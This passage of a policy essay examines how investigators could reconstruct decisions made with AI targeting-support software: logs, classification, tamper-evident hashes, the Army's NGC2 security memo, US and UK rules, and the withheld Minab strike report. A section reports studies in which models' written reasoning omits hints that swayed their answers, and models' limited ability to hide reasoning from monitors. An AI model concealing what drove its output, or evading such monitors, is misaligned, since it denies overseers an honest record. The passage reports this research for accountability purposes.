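Several companies may also hold the evidence. The Army's new network has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If the map program's clock runs a minute ahead of the approval program's, the combined log may show the captain approving a request before it reached her. When companies may be to blame, as in the FAA outage, each has a reason to hand over the records that favour it. The Los Angeles Times reports that former senior military officials who now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances, keep MSS running inside Central Command's headquarters. An investigator there may need help from the company whose product she is examining. Contracts should give the government complete logs in a readable format, without requiring a separate request for each case.

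Classification is a further obstacle, because one secret image can make a whole file secret. Reviewers can release more if the system marks the classification of each item separately, since the time of an approval or the version number of a model is often harmless to release. Without such releases, outside researchers have little to work with. Wood and colleagues write that their survey of military AI had to rely partly on educated guesswork about the more secret systems.

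People can also alter the evidence on purpose. A common protection is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a log entry and that changes if anyone edits the entry. If each entry includes the hash of the one before it, deleting an entry leaves the next one with a hash that doesn't match. This works only if an independent office keeps a copy of the latest hash, because an administrator who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate every hash after changing it.

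### Asking the model why

If an investigator asks the language model why it described the lorry as confirmed, its answer may not describe what caused the earlier output. The answer would be fluent, but the model would generate it as new text, in the same way as any other.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic checked on a small scale whether a model's account of its work matched its internal calculations. They traced those calculations as one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

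Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they reached the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a targeting system, the hint might be a sergeant's comment that the commander wants this target approved, and the written reasoning might omit it.

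Both models are now old, and they could often answer the questions without writing out their reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is so hard that they must write out the steps. The written reasoning is therefore worth saving as a lead. An investigator can follow up on a mention of an outdated photograph, for example, but the photograph may have affected the recommendation even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

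Recognition models have a similar problem. Some programs draw a heat map over the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the label. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that certain popular methods drew almost the same map after the researchers replaced much of what the model had learned with random numbers. Software that ranks options with a written formula is easier to explain, because anyone with the saved inputs and weights can repeat the calculation. For the other models, investigators get better evidence by changing one input at a time than by relying on the models' own explanations.

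People's explanations can be unreliable too. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason. The captain may sincerely remember in November that she looked at the picture. A sentence of reasons written when she approves the request will be more reliable than her later memory, although it is still her own account.

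### The Army's memo of September 2025

The US Army has had to deal with a network that lacked even basic logs. On 5 September 2025 its chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed an internal memo on the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which Anduril was building with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," it said, and the Army could not verify that the software was secure either. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings:

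- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The platform did not log what users did, so they could misuse classified information without leaving a trace.
- The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

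Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also complained in the memo of a rush to add functions without real oversight.

If the range had used this prototype, the investigator could not have found out who changed the warning age or whether the captain opened the picture. A security audit and an accountability audit would both have failed because they needed the same missing log.

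Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may be true and still not address the memo's complaints about access and logging, which concerned the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment was part of a process for ranking and fixing weaknesses. According to Pomerleau, the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks.

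The replies are partly persuasive. Anduril boasted that it had a working prototype eight weeks after winning the contract, and security reviews are meant to find flaws in early versions. But the Army already knew that logs mattered. In April 2025 it had issued its *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* to help detect unusual activity and investigate security incidents, though the policy covered business applications and so probably didn't apply to a battlefield network.

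By August 2026 the Army was calling the network "ready to scale" (U.S. Army's *Army leaders*). Officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the network. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. These changes address the unverified software. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the network now logs each user's actions, or whether an independent team has confirmed the fixes.

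Soldiers complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so the vendors redesigned the tablets to need only one login. This could make the logs less accurate, because if two soldiers share a tablet, the log may record both soldiers' actions under one name. A quick identity check for the few actions that matter most, such as approving a strike, would be a reasonable compromise.

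### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the best-known US rule on autonomy in war. The 2023 version covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover software that ranks targets for an officer. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or prioritize them, so a ranking program that sends approved targets straight to a launcher could count as part of the weapon. Even then, the program would not need the special senior review that the directive requires for most autonomous weapons. The directive is mainly concerned with design, testing and approval, and it would not give an investigator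 a record of what the officer saw on the screen.

In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told Emil Michael that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. He answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating". His examples were a mine-hunting system and a space-based interceptor, so a new version might still leave out decision support.

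Swanson, the official in charge of the Army's AI Layered Defense Framework, described it in *The Calculus of Caution* (2024), when it was still a plan. The framework sorts AI tools, including decision support, into three layers. Tools that could do little harm if an enemy compromised them get basic protection, more valuable software gets more, and models that "cannot be compromised" get the strongest available defences. It makes sense to spend most on the systems that matter most. But program managers assess their own systems and are also responsible for delivering them on time. Swanson defines risk as failing to achieve an objective and says that some potential for harm or injury has to be tolerated. Under that definition, if a battery destroys the wrong lorry, the error matters mainly as a failure to hit the intended target.

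The UK's equivalent, *JSP 936*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, has a wider reach because it applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It sets requirements for each stage of a system's life and has defence organisations appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI, so the investigator would at least know whom to ask. But it is an internal policy, so the ministry enforces it on itself, and a member of the public can't use it to obtain a log.

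The US defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 could add legal duties. The version that the House Armed Services Committee passed by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June would create a program to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The lorry would presumably count as an incident, and a collection of such cases would greatly help performance audits. The bill would also have the Pentagon try out near-real-time security monitoring in command systems (MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). Another clause would speed up deployment of new AI models, which would leave investigators with more versions to preserve.

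In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The captain's approval after 38 seconds might well satisfy this provision. None of the published descriptions of the two bills mentions a duty to save what the user saw or the options the software left out. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called its future uncertain.

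### The unreleased report on Minab

Good records and a finished investigation don't guarantee that anyone outside the military learns the result. The Pentagon began its full investigation of the Minab strike in March 2026 on the orders of Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the command that carried out the strike. In May, Cooper promised Congress transparency. In June, the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

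The Pentagon's stated position has hardly changed since. In July an official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing" and had no updates to announce, and the department gave almost the same answer in October. Cooper called the investigation "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American, and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Yet officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

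A second review may never have taken place. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the military completed two phases of its damage assessment within a week and that these confirmed US responsibility. It says the Pentagon never authorised the third phase, in which the DIA would normally examine all the available information to find the causes. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the same CNN report. The Jerusalem Post article describes the investigation that began in March as a separate one that included interviews with service members. Having two separate inquiries would explain why some officials called the work nearly complete while others said nobody had done a detailed analysis.

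On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded the findings within a week. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the senators wanted the military to finish the investigation, brief Congress, publish an unclassified version and present a plan with specific steps to prevent another such strike. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers pressed Hegseth for answers about civilian casualties in Iran. A week later Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the military should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

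A military can legitimately withhold parts of such a report to protect intelligence sources, weapon details and the rights of people who may face discipline. A nine-month delay is also not extraordinary by itself. The British summary on the Tornado appeared in the year after the aircraft was shot down, and the US military took almost seven months to release its report on the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. But the Pentagon published a censored version of the Vincennes inquiry within seven weeks, so it can publish quickly. Sources also told Bloomberg in October that the plan was to make the timing depend on an election, and the need for secrecy does not explain that. According to The Straits Times, which carried the Bloomberg report, officials had not made a final decision on the timing.

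Other armed forces that use MSS or similar software need to know whether its users expected it to catch old data and what their screens displayed, but for now these forces have to rely on leaks.

### Who can compel access

Cooper and Hegseth could release the findings or order others to do so. Several bodies outside their chain of command have limited legal powers.

The department's inspector general can demand nearly any Pentagon record. The defense secretary may stop an inquiry that touches on current operations or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. GAO has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, though it rarely does, and the White House can block some requests. Journalists and relatives can file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. An ally that buys the software has only the rights in its contract, so it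 should ask for its own logs before signing.

Congress is the strongest of these, but the majority controls its powers. The senators' letter in July had no legal force because Democrats did not control a committee that could issue a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify. Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, weighing new Iran strikes, faces a divided party* (2026). A subpoena can take months to enforce if the administration resists, and withholding money often works faster. The defence act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave Congress unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats.

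The Pentagon can also make it harder for members of Congress to see things for themselves. 72news.ru, a Russian regional site relaying The Atlantic's reporting, says a memo of 3 March 2026 ended support for congressional visits to Central Command's region unless Hegseth personally approved them. He reportedly turned down requests from both parties, including one from Ernst.

The House bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could therefore delay the report indefinitely by calling the investigation ongoing. A fixed calendar date, with an interim report due if the work is unfinished, would prevent this. The bill would send the report only to the committee, so a public, unclassified version would need a separate requirement.

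A committee that receives the report can't check the investigators' conclusions without the underlying records. It could demand specific records, including the software versions, the settings, the warnings about the age of data and the screens that staff saw in late February. It could also order the Pentagon and its suppliers to preserve them now, because a log that keeps entries for only one year would start losing them in February 2027.
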